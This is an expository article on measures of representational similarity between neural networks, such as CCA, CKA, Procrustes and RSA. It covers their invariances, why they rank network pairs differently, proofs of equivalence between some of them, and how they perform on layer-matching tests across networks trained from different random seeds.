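# Testing Neural Network Similarity Measures Against Function and Mechanism

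## What does a similarity score measure, and what could show that it is right?

A similarity measure for neural networks is a formula that compares two networks, or two layers of one network, by their internal activity. Researchers run both networks on the same inputs, record the outputs of the artificial neurons in a chosen layer of each, and use the formula to reduce the two records to a single score. They have used these scores to track how networks change during training, to compare wide networks with narrow ones, and to judge how much a small network has learned from a larger one it was trained to imitate. More than thirty such formulas exist, and they can lead to very different conclusions about how similar the same two networks are.

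### Representations and invariance

A network passes each input through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, one per neuron, called its activations. For *n* inputs, the activations of a layer with *p* neurons form an *n* × *p* matrix, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. This matrix is the layer's representation. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of the field by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), defines a representational similarity measure as a function that takes two such matrices, computed from the same inputs, and returns one number. Some measures return a distance, so a lower number means the representations are more alike.

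Each row can be seen as a point in a space with *p* axes, which makes a representation a cloud of *n* points. The fifth neuron of one network has no particular correspondence to the fifth neuron of another, so comparing representations entry by entry would be useless. Each measure therefore has invariances, which are changes to the cloud that don't affect the score. Nearly all measures are invariant to reordering the neurons. Many are also invariant to rotating or reflecting the whole cloud, rescaling it uniformly, or shifting it by a constant. The most permissive are invariant to any invertible linear transformation, which can stretch the cloud in some directions and squash it in others but can't flatten it completely in any direction.

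Researchers disagree about how permissive a similarity measure should be. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) favoured a permissive measure, one that ignores invertible linear transformations of a representation. The argument for this is algebraic. The next layer multiplies the representation *X* by a weight matrix *W*. If we replace *X* with *XA*, for any invertible matrix *A*, and *W* with *A*⁻¹*W*, the product doesn't change, so the network still computes the same function.

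*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) raises two objections to measures that ignore all linear maps. The first is that such measures can't tell representations apart when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs and its matrix has full rank. The matrix's columns then span every possible pattern over those inputs, so some linear map turns any such representation into any other, and the measure must give them all the same score. This is a practical problem because some convolutional networks (the standard design for images) have layers with more neurons than their training set has examples. The second objection is that training is sensitive to stretching. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, progresses fastest along directions of large variance, and networks that start from different random weights end up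 with similar large-variance directions. A measure that ignores the relative scale of directions therefore discards something networks reliably learn. The paper concludes that a measure should ignore rotation and uniform rescaling but not linear maps in general.

This disagreement is partly about what one wants to know. There is reason to side with Raghu and colleagues if the question is what the next layer could read out, and with Kornblith and colleagues if it is what training tends to produce.

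### The measures

In the formulas below, *X* has *p*₁ columns and *Y* has *p*₂, with *p*₁ no larger than *p*₂, and every column has mean zero. The Frobenius norm, written with a subscript *F*, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The nuclear norm, written with a star, is the sum of its singular values.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) starts from the weighted sum of *X*'s columns and the weighted sum of *Y*'s columns that correlate most strongly with each other. That correlation is ρ₁. The next pair of weighted sums must be uncorrelated with the first pair and gives ρ₂, and so on up to *p*₁. The usual score is the average:

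$$\mathrm{CCA}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i=1}^{p_1}\rho_i$$

In an invented example, each of two layers has one neuron with a variance of 100 and one with a variance of 1. Averaging gives a score of 0.5 if the high-variance neurons agree perfectly and the low-variance ones are unrelated to anything. It gives the same score if only the low-variance neurons agree.

Two variants try to repair this. Raghu and colleagues' SVCCA first throws away the smallest directions, typically keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance, and then applies CCA. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, noticed that many canonical directions went on changing long after a network's performance had settled, and took these for noise. Their projection-weighted version, PWCCA, replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

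$$\mathrm{PWCCA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j|\langle h_i,x_j\rangle|$$

Here *h*ᵢ is the *i*-th weighted sum from *X*, scaled to unit length, and *x*ⱼ is the *j*-th column of *X*. A direction gets more weight if it accounts for more of the original activity. The two cases in the example now score 0.91 and 0.09. Because the weights come from *X* alone, swapping the two networks can change the result.

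Linear regression is also lopsided. It predicts every column of *X* from the columns of *Y* and reports the share of variance explained:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\min_B\lVert X-YB\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}$$

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues brought into this field, begins with pairs of inputs. For each network one fills an *n* × *n* table with the inner products between inputs, a rough record of which inputs the network treats alike. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, each read as one long list of numbers:

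$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

Kornblith and colleagues showed that this equals a sum of squared overlaps between the principal directions of the two clouds, each multiplied by the variances of both directions. High-variance directions therefore dominate the sum. In the two-neuron example, CKA is 0.9999 when only the high-variance neurons agree and 0.0001 when only the low-variance neurons agree.

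The orthogonal Procrustes distance is what remains after rotating or reflecting one cloud onto the other as closely as possible:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F=\sqrt{\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*}$$

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) uses the square of this distance after scaling both matrices to a Frobenius norm of one, so the result lies between 0 and 2. On that scale, the two cases in the example score 0.02 and 1.98.

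Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. Like CKA, it compares tables of values for pairs of inputs, but the researcher chooses how to calculate the values and how to compare the tables. A common method defines the dissimilarity between two inputs as one minus the correlation between their activations, then computes a rank correlation between the two tables, using each pair of inputs once. The choice of dissimilarity matters because rotating the activation space preserves Euclidean distances between inputs but generally changes correlations across neurons.

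Nearest-neighbour overlap keeps only local information. For each input *i*, find its *k* closest inputs in each representation, then average the share they have in common:

$$\mathrm{overlap}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

A common variant, the Jaccard version, divides the number of shared neighbours by the size of the union of the two neighbour sets instead of by *k*. If two representations share five of every input's ten neighbours, the overlap is 0.5 and the Jaccard score is 0.33, so scores from the two versions are not interchangeable.

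All of these measures ignore the order of the neurons. They differ in what else they ignore:

| Measure | Rotation or reflection | Uniform rescaling | Any invertible linear change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | ignores | ignores | ignores |
| PWCCA | ignores for *Y* only | ignores | ignores for *Y* only |
| Linear regression of *X* on *Y* | ignores | ignores | ignores for *Y* only |
| Linear CKA | ignores | ignores | reacts |
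| Orthogonal Procrustes | ignores | ignores if normalised | reacts |
| RSA (Euclidean distances, rank correlation) | ignores | ignores | reacts |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | ignores | ignores | reacts |

The table differs from Klabunde and colleagues on one point. They list PWCCA as sensitive to neuron order, but its weights add up contributions from all the columns, so reordering the columns does not change them.

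### Similar in what respect?

Between 2017 and 2021, researchers disagreed about whether networks that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes their starting weights, learn similar representations. Raghu and colleagues found nearly identical ones in a toy task, but Morcos and colleagues judged the later layers of image classifiers "quite diverse". *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) looked for groups of neurons in each network that could linearly reproduce the other's, and found very little similarity in almost all convolutional layers. Kornblith and colleagues then used CKA to match corresponding layers across seeds, and by 2021 Ding and colleagues were asking which of the measures, if any, could be trusted.

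More careful arithmetic could not have settled the matter. Goodman (2020), in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, the French translation of a much older essay, "Seven Strictures on Similarity", argues that counting shared properties can never show which things are alike. If every class that a thing belongs to counts as a property, then in a universe of *n* things, every two things share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties. Some properties therefore have to matter more than others, and which ones matter depends on who is comparing the things. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the colour and shape of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the owner cares about where they are going.

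Psychologists took the criticism seriously but did not give up on similarity. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) accept that one must be able to specify the respects in which two things are alike. They cite an experiment in which people judged a raccoon and a snake much more similar after the experimenter mentioned pets. They defend similarity by arguing that the process of comparison fixes these respects systematically.

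A formula specifies the respect in which two things are compared more strictly than any human judge. Linear CKA has one definite meaning, and its invariances determine exactly which differences do not affect the score. But Goodman also argued that once the respect is named, the word "similar" adds nothing, and that still applies here. A CKA of 0.9 means that two tables of inner products are aligned to that degree. This is true by calculation, but researchers almost always compute the score to infer something else about the two networks, and that inference can be wrong. Kornblith and colleagues call the measurement of similarity "an ill-defined problem", since it is unclear which aspects of a representation a measure should focus on. It only makes sense to ask whether a measure is right once one has said what it should be right about and has some way to find that out without the measure.

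### Geometry, behaviour and mechanism

People draw three different conclusions from a high score. The weakest is that the two networks have the same geometry, meaning that their clouds of points match on these inputs, apart from the changes that the measure ignores. A stronger conclusion is functional similarity, which means that the networks give the same outputs or perform equally well. The strongest is that they share a mechanism and get from input to output through the same causal steps.

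The first two are only loosely connected. Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classifying layer accounts for the whole difference. But networks with the same outputs may also have dissimilar representations. A high similarity score guarantees little either, because the measure may ignore a difference that matters. For example, if a measure ignores column order and is applied to the outputs themselves, it will rate a network that always swaps "cat" and "dog" as identical to one that gets both right.

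Similarity scores are even less direct evidence of mechanism than of function. A representation records a network's intermediate results, but not the weights that produced them or which parts of them later layers use. Two networks could therefore compute matching representations in different ways, or use different directions in matching representations. Matching outputs do not establish a shared mechanism either. For example, one network might recognise the animal in a photograph while another reads a small mark in the corner that indicates the label. The two will agree on every photograph whose mark is correct.

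### What could serve as a check

A ground truth is an independent fact about how alike two networks are, which can be used to check a similarity score. In *ReSi*, a benchmark for similarity measures, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) say that no general ground truth exists, because networks can differ in too many ways, so they use two partial substitutes.

Grounding by prediction tests a similarity measure against the networks' outputs. If two networks differ in accuracy, or answer individual inputs differently, a good measure should show a larger difference between their representations. Outputs are easy to observe and their meaning is clear. But a difference in outputs may come from the final classifier, in which case the measure should show no difference between the representations.

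Grounding by design relies on how the researchers built or trained the networks. They might train one group on correct labels and another on random ones, or add a telltale mark to the training images of only one group. The measure must then score networks within a group as more similar than networks from different groups. Similarly, the layer test of Kornblith and colleagues requires a measure to score a layer as more similar to its counterpart in a network trained from another seed than to any other layer. The quality of these tests depends on their assumptions about which networks or layers are similar. Ding and colleagues started from the intuition that networks differing only in seed are similar, but had to refine it because some of the variation between seeds affects accuracy.

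Neither approach tests mechanism directly, although a design can come close if the researchers know what each network relies on. Grounding by intervention is more direct. Researchers make corresponding changes inside the two networks, such as removing a direction from a layer, and check whether the effects are the same.

In early work on these measures, Raghu and colleagues trained two networks from different seeds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and used SVCCA to find the directions that a layer of 512 neurons shared across the two. They then projected the layer's activity onto the top 25 of these directions. Accuracy stayed nearly as high as with all 512, so these 25 directions carried most of what the network needed. When they instead kept individual neurons, chosen at random or for being the most active, they needed many more than 25 to match that accuracy.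 Neither comparison used the layer's own highest-variance directions, so the shared directions may have worked because they had high variance and not because they were shared.

Morcos and colleagues compared the eighth layers of 200 networks that had the same architecture but different learning rates (the step size in training). CCA distances sorted the networks into five groups, which almost perfectly matched the groups that earlier experiments had found by ablation (silencing more and more of each network and measuring how well it still performed). The match is good evidence that the distances track something with causal consequences. It is weaker evidence about mechanism, because the learning rate may have shaped both groupings, and two networks can be equally sensitive to ablation for different reasons.

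## Why do measures rank the same pairs of networks differently?

Two similarity measures can disagree about which of two networks is closer to a third, even when both use exactly the same activations. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, with three architectures and three nonlinearities. They then scored each network against recordings from two areas of the frontal cortex, made while monkeys attended to either the colour or the motion of a field of dots. The measures ranked the networks differently and also disagreed about whether the networks matched the recordings more closely than two baselines did, both of which were altered copies of the recordings.

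Much of the evidence on disagreement between measures comes from comparing models with brains. These comparisons use the same formulas as comparisons between two artificial networks, but one of the two matrices comes from recorded neurons.

### How often they disagree

In *Conclusions about neural network to brain alignment are profoundly impacted by the similarity measure*, Soni and colleagues (2024) found that the ranking of models by their similarity to the brain depends on the measure used. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, quote the correlations from that study between measures across a collection of models. Scores from ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) correlated at 0.73 with RSA and at 0.67 with CKA, while RSA and CKA correlated at 0.64.

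Yamins and Nayebi describe the measures as reasonably correlated, which is fair for telling very good models from very bad ones but less reassuring for ranking them. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.73 means that the two measures put about 24% of all pairs of models in opposite orders, and a correlation of 0.64 means about 28%. Models near the top of a ranking often have close scores, so the top-ranked model is especially likely to change with the measure.

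Agreement can also be much closer than this. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization during scene perception* (2025) compares alignment scores across regions of the brain. Switching from Pearson to Spearman correlation within RSA gave scores that correlated at 0.99 with the originals, and switching from RSA to CKA gave a correlation of 0.91. But RSA and CKA still differed systematically, with CKA raising the scores of one higher visual region and lowering those of the early visual areas. How closely RSA and CKA agree depends on which versions are used and on how much the things being compared differ.

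*How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports a much lower figure. Across 80 models and 69 scores from Brain-Score, a public benchmark that scores vision models against brain recordings and behaviour, the average correlation between scores was only 0.198, and some correlations were negative. Each metric in the paper is a whole test, with its own data and task as well as a formula, so two metrics may disagree because one concerns early visual cortex and the other concerns the mistakes people make when they classify pictures. The result is therefore weak evidence about how far CKA and RSA would disagree on the same data, and better evidence that being brain-like is not one property.

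Ahlert and colleagues also found that a model's rank depends on how its scores are combined. Brain-Score averages a model's neural and behavioural scores, and the behavioural scores account for 95.25% of the variance in the average, against 33.33% for the neural scores. The two best models overall ranked only 71st and 75th on the neural scores. Averaging each model's ranks instead of its raw scores produced an order that correlated at only 0.47 with the official one.

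### The same directions with different variances

Some of the disagreement between formulas can be worked out exactly. Any centred representation splits into directions. Each direction has a pattern of high and low values over the inputs, called a singular vector, and a strength, called a singular value. If the representation is scaled to a total variance of 1, the square of each singular value is that direction's share of the variance.

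Suppose two representations have the same singular vectors and differ only in their singular values, *s*ᵢ for one and *t*ᵢ for the other. The squared Procrustes distance and linear CKA then reduce to

$$d^2=\sum_i (s_i-t_i)^2,\qquad \mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_i s_i^2\,t_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^4}\,\sqrt{\sum_i t_i^4}}$$

Procrustes compares the strengths themselves, while CKA multiplies their squares. CCA gives a perfect score as long as no direction has vanished.

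This is enough to reverse a ranking. In an invented example, representation A has one direction with a variance of 0.5 and fifty with a variance of 0.01 each. B keeps only the top direction, which now has all the variance. C keeps all 51 directions but spreads the variance more evenly, with 0.25 in the top direction and 0.015 in each of the others.

| Measure | A and B | A and C | Closer to A |
|---|---|---|---|
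| Linear CKA (higher means more similar) | 0.990 | 0.966 | B |
| Squared Procrustes distance (lower means more similar) | 0.59 | 0.07 | C |
| CCA (higher means more similar) | 1 or 0.02, depending on the divisor | 1 | tie, or C |

B is missing fifty of A's 51 directions, which together hold half of A's variance, but its CKA with A is almost perfect because CKA squares the variance of each direction. The squared variances of the fifty small directions add up to 0.005, compared with 0.25 for the large one.

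These numbers don't show which ranking is right. If the fifty small directions are noise that later layers don't use, B has kept everything that matters and CKA gives the more useful answer. But if later layers do use them, B is a badly damaged copy of A.

Cloos and colleagues derived the same contrast for a slightly different case, replacing a single direction of a representation with random noise of equal variance. CKA falls by an amount proportional to the square of that direction's variance, while a similarity version of Procrustes (one minus half the squared distance) falls by an amount proportional to the variance itself. Replacing one of A's small directions this way would lower CKA by about 0.0004 and the Procrustes similarity by 0.01, 25 times as much. Measurements on five sets of monkey recordings matched the derivation.

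To see how this affects intermediate scores, Cloos and colleagues started with a matrix of random noise, gradually adjusted it to raise its similarity to a real recording, and tracked which of the recording's directions it had picked up. Under every measure, the matrix picked up the strongest direction first. When they maximised an angular version of Procrustes, it picked up weaker directions at fairly low scores, but under CKA it picked up many of them only when the score was close to 1. The difference between the measures disappeared when they used a two-dimensional target with equal variance in both directions. Random numbers with the same variances as the recordings also gave nearly the same results as the recordings. So how much CKA and Procrustes differ depends largely on how variance is spread across directions in the data.

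The relationship is also one-sided. Cloos and colleagues pushed both scores towards chosen values at once and found that a high Procrustes similarity forced CKA to be high, but a high CKA left Procrustes with a wide range. They showed this for one recording, and the example above fits it. A CKA of exactly 1 means that the representations match apart from rotation and scale, so the two measures must agree there. Yamins and Nayebi prove that a CKA close enough to 1 guarantees a correspondingly good Procrustes fit, but it has to be very close, since A and B have a CKA of 0.990 and are still 0.59 apart by Procrustes.

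### One name, several formulas

Measures with the same name can also disagree. In *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) went through the code that accompanied five papers and needed 12 names to tell apart the versions of CKA. The versions differ in three choices.

One choice is how to fill the table that compares inputs with each other. Linear CKA uses inner products, but other versions use a function that decreases with distance, which gives more weight to close neighbours. Another choice is how to estimate the statistical dependence between the two tables from a limited number of inputs. The usual estimate has a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/*m* for *m* inputs, and other estimates have a smaller bias or none. The last choice is whether to report the cosine between the tables or convert it to an angle.

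Cloos, Yang and Cueva ran the versions on 100 pairs of artificial datasets, each pair a matrix and a copy with some noise added. The scores for a single pair varied widely, and no simple rescaling converted one version's scores into another's. The datasets had only 40 inputs and 20 features, which probably exaggerates the effect of the choice of estimator, since the biases shrink as inputs are added. More inputs would not remove the difference between a linear table and one that gives more weight to near neighbours.

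Only some of these choices can change the ranking. Converting a cosine to an angle changes the scores but not their order, so it causes problems only when someone compares numbers across papers. Using a different table or estimator can also change the order.

CCA has a similar problem, which is why one cell in the table above holds two numbers. A and B share one direction perfectly, so their correlations add up to 1. Ding and colleagues divide this sum by the number of neurons in whichever network comes first, while *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) divides it by the number in the smaller network. If A has 51 neurons, B has one, and A comes first, the first rule gives 1/51, or 0.02, and the second gives 1. The first score is low because B lacks most of A, and the second is high because everything in B is also in A.

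### Measures that turn out to be the same

There is a more hopeful line of work, which shows that some rival measures are one measure in different clothes. Kang and colleagues write CCA as a sum of the same squared overlaps that make up CKA, but without the variances as weights. With *M*ᵢⱼ for the overlap between direction *i* of one representation and direction *j* of the other, and λᵢ and μⱼ for their variances,

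$$\mathrm{CCA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}}{\min(p_1,p_2)},\qquad \mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,M_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

This version of CCA averages the squared correlations. Rescaling every direction to the same variance makes the weights in CKA constant, and the two formulas then coincide for layers of equal width with no zero-variance directions. The two measures therefore differ only in whether they weight directions by variance.

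Procrustes and CKA use the same information but combine it differently. CKA doesn't match neurons; it compares two matrices of similarities between inputs, one for each network. Procrustes rotates one network's neurons onto the other's, but Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, proved that the Procrustes distance can be calculated from the same two matrices. It equals the Bures distance between them, a quantity known from quantum information theory. Procrustes adds up the singular values of *X*ᵀ*Y*, whereas CKA adds up their squares, and this difference is enough to produce the reversal in the table. Harvey and colleagues call the relationship between the measures "rather loose" and do not expect them to be interchangeable in practice.

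RSA and CKA are closer still. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, argued that they are largely the same once RSA includes a centring step, and Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, states the result exactly. Suppose that RSA uses squared Euclidean distances and compares the two tables by their cosine. If *K* is the table of inner products, the squared distance between inputs *i* and *j* is

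$$D_{ij}=K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}$$

Centring a table means subtracting the mean of each row and each column and adding back the overall mean. This removes *K*ᵢᵢ, which is constant along a row, and *K*ⱼⱼ, which is constant down a column, leaving −2 times the centred *K*. Both networks' tables have the factor of −2, so it cancels in the cosine, and the result is linear CKA.

Without centring, measures that compare pairs of inputs can give very different results. Suppose one network places three inputs at 1, −1 and 0 on a line, and another places them at 1, 1 and −2. Linear CKA is 0 because the two patterns are uncorrelated. The squared distances between the three pairs of inputs are 4, 1 and 1 in one network and 0, 9 and 9 in the other, and the cosine between these lists is 1/3. Williams points out that the uncentred cosine can't fall below 1/3 for three points in a plane, so it makes unrelated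 representations look somewhat similar. Many researchers instead correlate the distances, which gives −1 here.

This helps explain how RSA and CKA can be mathematically equivalent but correlate at only 0.64 across models. The proof applies to RSA with squared Euclidean distances, centring and a cosine. RSA usually uses correlations instead of both the distances and the cosine, and Williams excludes the rank-based versions because they are hard to analyse.

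The usual version of RSA may still agree with CKA on broad questions. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, tested how clearly each measure separates 35 vision models into families that share an architecture and type of training. They divided the difference between average similarity within and across families by the typical spread of the scores, which gave 3.95 for RSA and 3.91 for linear CKA. Wu and colleagues connect this to Williams's proof, though their RSA used correlation distances, which the proof does not cover. But two measures can separate the families equally well while ordering the models inside each family differently.

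### Redundant neurons and hard tasks

Yamins and Nayebi give two possible reasons for the differences that Soni and colleagues found. One is redundancy. For example, one layer might have two uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, and a second layer might have ten copies of the first neuron and one of the second. The next layer can divide its weights on the copies by ten, so the network's function is unchanged, and linear regression predicts each layer perfectly from the other. But in the second layer, one direction has ten times the variance of the other, so CKA between the layers drops to 0.77. This is another case of layers with shared singular vectors.

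The other possible reason is uneven sampling in the recordings. If electrodes pick up many neurons of one type and few of another, the data will look as if the brain had made extra copies of the first type. RSA and CKA scores will then change, even if the model and the brain agree perfectly. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether the discrepancy comes from the networks or from the experiment.

They also make a bolder claim, that the choice of measure matters little for networks that solve hard tasks. Their argument starts from the nonlinearity between layers, which acts on each neuron separately. If a linear map matched two networks' activity before the nonlinearity by mixing neurons together, the nonlinearity would distort the two representations differently, and no linear map could match them afterwards. So if a linear map matches the networks both before and after the nonlinearity, their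 individual neurons must also correspond, apart from rescaling, provided that the task makes use of the neurons' nonlinearity.

The strength of the guarantee depends on how hard the task is. The share of neurons that must match is at least *m*/*d*, where *d* is the width of the layer and *m* is the smallest number of nonlinear neurons that a network of the same design would need in that layer to solve the task. If the task needs 100 such neurons and the layer has 512, the theorem guarantees a match for only about a fifth of the layer. The guarantee is therefore strongest when the layer has few more neurons than the task requires. This is a real restriction, because in the early experiment by Raghu and colleagues, 25 directions of a 512-neuron layer were enough to keep accuracy nearly intact.

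Even when every neuron has a partner in the other network, the theorem does not determine how many copies of that neuron each network has, so RSA and CKA can still give low scores to networks that regression matches perfectly. Yamins and Nayebi accept this and propose removing the redundant part before computing either measure. They show that the remaining core behaves as their theory requires. Researchers ordinarily publish scores without that correction, and these scores can still depend on the choice of measure even when the task is hard.

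## Does a measure match the same layers across networks trained from different seeds?

In the layer test of Kornblith and colleagues, a measure should score the fifth layer of one network as more similar to the fifth layer of a copy trained from another seed than to the copy's second or eighth layer. The ground truth is the position of each layer, so the test uses only the order of the scores and doesn't specify how high any score should be.

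### The test and its results

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, each from different starting weights. The network has ten layers, and they left out the last one, which outputs the class scores. For each of the other nine layers in one copy, they computed its similarity to all nine layers in another copy and picked the highest score. The match is correct if the two layers have the same position. With *L* layers and a set *P* of ordered pairs of networks, a measure *s* has the accuracy

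$$\frac{1}{L\,|P|}\sum_{(a,b)\in P}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_j\, s\big(X_i^{(a)},X_j^{(b)}\big)=i\Big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct match and 0 otherwise. Guessing would get one layer in nine right.

They repeated the test on ten transformers (the architecture behind most language models) trained to translate English into German. Each transformer had 12 sublayers to match, and the test treated each of 75,804 word fragments as an input. The activations can be read at four points within a sublayer, so the table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the four.

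| Measure | Convolutional network (%) | Transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
| CKA weighted towards near neighbours | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |
| Guessing | 11.1 | 8.3 |

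On the convolutional network, linear CKA matched almost every layer, while the CCA family did about as well as guessing or worse. On the transformer, whose results are in an appendix, every measure did far better than guessing, and CCA with squared correlations beat linear CKA at three of the four points.

### Why CCA fails on wide layers

Measures that are invariant to all invertible linear maps can't tell layers apart when the layers have at least as many neurons as there are inputs. All the candidates then tie in the layer test, so accuracy is at chance.

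This happened in *Beyond Activation Alignment* (Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani, 2026), which trained ten small convolutional networks of the same type and compared eight layers using 1,024 images. In the design that Kornblith and colleagues published, the narrowest of these layers has 2,304 neurons (64 channels at 36 positions in the image). CCA scored 12.5%, or one in eight, for every pair of networks. Linear CKA scored 94.4%.

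Such ties can't be the whole explanation for the original result, because the widest layer in Kornblith and colleagues' network has 16,384 neurons, fewer than the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set they used. But even below that limit, width matters. By chance alone, a layer with 16,384 neurons can linearly reproduce about a third of the variance of any pattern over 50,000 images, whereas one with 2,304 neurons can reproduce about 5%. This raises the scores of wide layers whatever they represent, which may be why plain CCA did even worse than guessing. In the transformer, all layers have the same width and the inputs far outnumber the neurons, so wide layers no longer have this advantage. CCA's failure is therefore good evidence against using it on wide layers with too few inputs, but much weaker evidence that a measure should never ignore linear maps.

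Linear CKA matches layers well in some architectures but not in others. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) trained ten copies each of ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 8 blocks, and ViT-Ti, a small image transformer with 12 blocks. Linear CKA correctly matched 96.1% of the blocks between copies of ResNet-18, but only 34.8% between copies of ViT-Ti. PWCCA did no better than chance on either network.

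Procrustes scored 66.0% on this test for Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani, but only 19.2% on ResNet-18 and 18.3% on ViT-Ti for Balogh and Jelasity. One possible reason is that the formula Balogh and Jelasity give does not first scale the two representations to the same size, whereas the version used by Ding and colleagues does. Without that step, a layer with almost no activity can be closer to a given layer than that layer's true counterpart is, because its small values add little to the distance.

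### Corresponding layers need not be the closest

A wrong match counts against the measure only if the corresponding layers are the most alike. Many modern networks have residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, so each block only adjusts what it receives. Kornblith and colleagues found that in one such network, the activations just after each addition resemble one another, while the activations inside the blocks do not. *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (2021) found the same pattern between networks with different starting weights. Layers inside the blocks mostly resembled only their counterparts, while layers after the additions also closely resembled the layers near their counterparts. The test is therefore harder when the activations are taken after the additions than when they are taken inside the blocks.

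Comparing several measures on the same activations can help show whether low accuracy comes from the measure or from the layers. In the translation transformers, linear CKA had its lowest accuracy, 73.6%, just after the residual addition. At that point, CKA weighted towards near neighbours reached 98.1% and CCA with squared correlations reached 95.2%. The sublayers were therefore distinguishable, and linear CKA failed to detect the difference, probably because it lay in directions of small variance. For ViT-Ti, none of the measures that Balogh and Jelasity tried did better than linear CKA, so its blocks may be nearly interchangeable, or all the measures may have failed to detect the differences between them.

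A measure should sometimes fail this test. Kornblith and colleagues made a convolutional network eight times deeper by repeating its layers, which lowered its accuracy. More than half of the layers had high linear CKA similarity to the last one. When they trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations, its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. The later layers did little, so a measure that reliably told them apart would have been detecting differences of no obvious importance.

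Correspondence can also be coarser than single layers. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) compared vision models by nearest-neighbour overlap and found three broad blocks of mutually similar layers. The final layers were never the best match. *Model Stitching* (2023) found each layer extremely similar to all the earlier layers of the other network, although the expected result was one counterpart per layer.

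### Passing by registering depth alone

A measure can also pass this test for a poor reason. For example, a measure could reduce each layer to its total variance and score two layers as similar if these numbers are close. If total variance falls steadily with depth in every copy, this measure will match every layer correctly, even though it ignores which inputs the layers represent similarly.

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani's results suggest that this worry is realistic. Their measure, S-RAS, compares layers by how strongly each responds to small changes in the image along a chosen set of directions. A good part of its success at matching layers came from a single number per layer, the layer's overall sensitivity. With 768 directions taken from the main patterns of variation in the images, S-RAS matched 93.8% of layers, but only 78.1% after they divided out this number. With random directions,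 the same step lowered accuracy from 85.1% to 55.7%.

CKA can't pass in exactly this way, because it ignores overall scale and is high only when two layers represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. But two layers at the same depth might do that just because the architecture has blurred and pooled the image to the same degree by then. One control is to run the test on untrained copies of the networks. Kornblith and colleagues found that trained networks are much less similar to untrained ones than to each other, so the score reflects training. But a layer can be matched correctly even with a low score, as long as the other candidates score lower.

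A more basic limit is that the test assumes every pair of networks it compares is alike, so it does not check whether a measure can detect differences between networks. A measure could match every layer and still miss a change that ruins one network's accuracy. Passing is best treated as a minimum requirement, and only for architectures whose layers are known to be distinct.

### The seed baseline

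The typical similarity score between networks that differ only in seed, called the seed baseline, also helps us interpret other scores. Suppose linear CKA between a narrow and a wide network is 0.80. If two narrow networks with different seeds typically score 0.82, the extra width has made little difference, but if they typically score 0.98, it has made a large one. Kornblith and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they found that networks were generally more similar to others of the same width than to the widest network they trained.

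The baseline varies across networks and layers. In the same experiments, CKA between seeds approached 1 as the layers got wider, sooner for early layers. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) found that networks trained on a single task from three different seeds could have quite variable CKA scores, and that training on several tasks at once made the seeds more consistent. A baseline therefore has to come from networks of the same width, at the same layer and with the same training. Its spread matters as much as its average, because a score within the ordinary range between seeds is not evidence of an additional difference.

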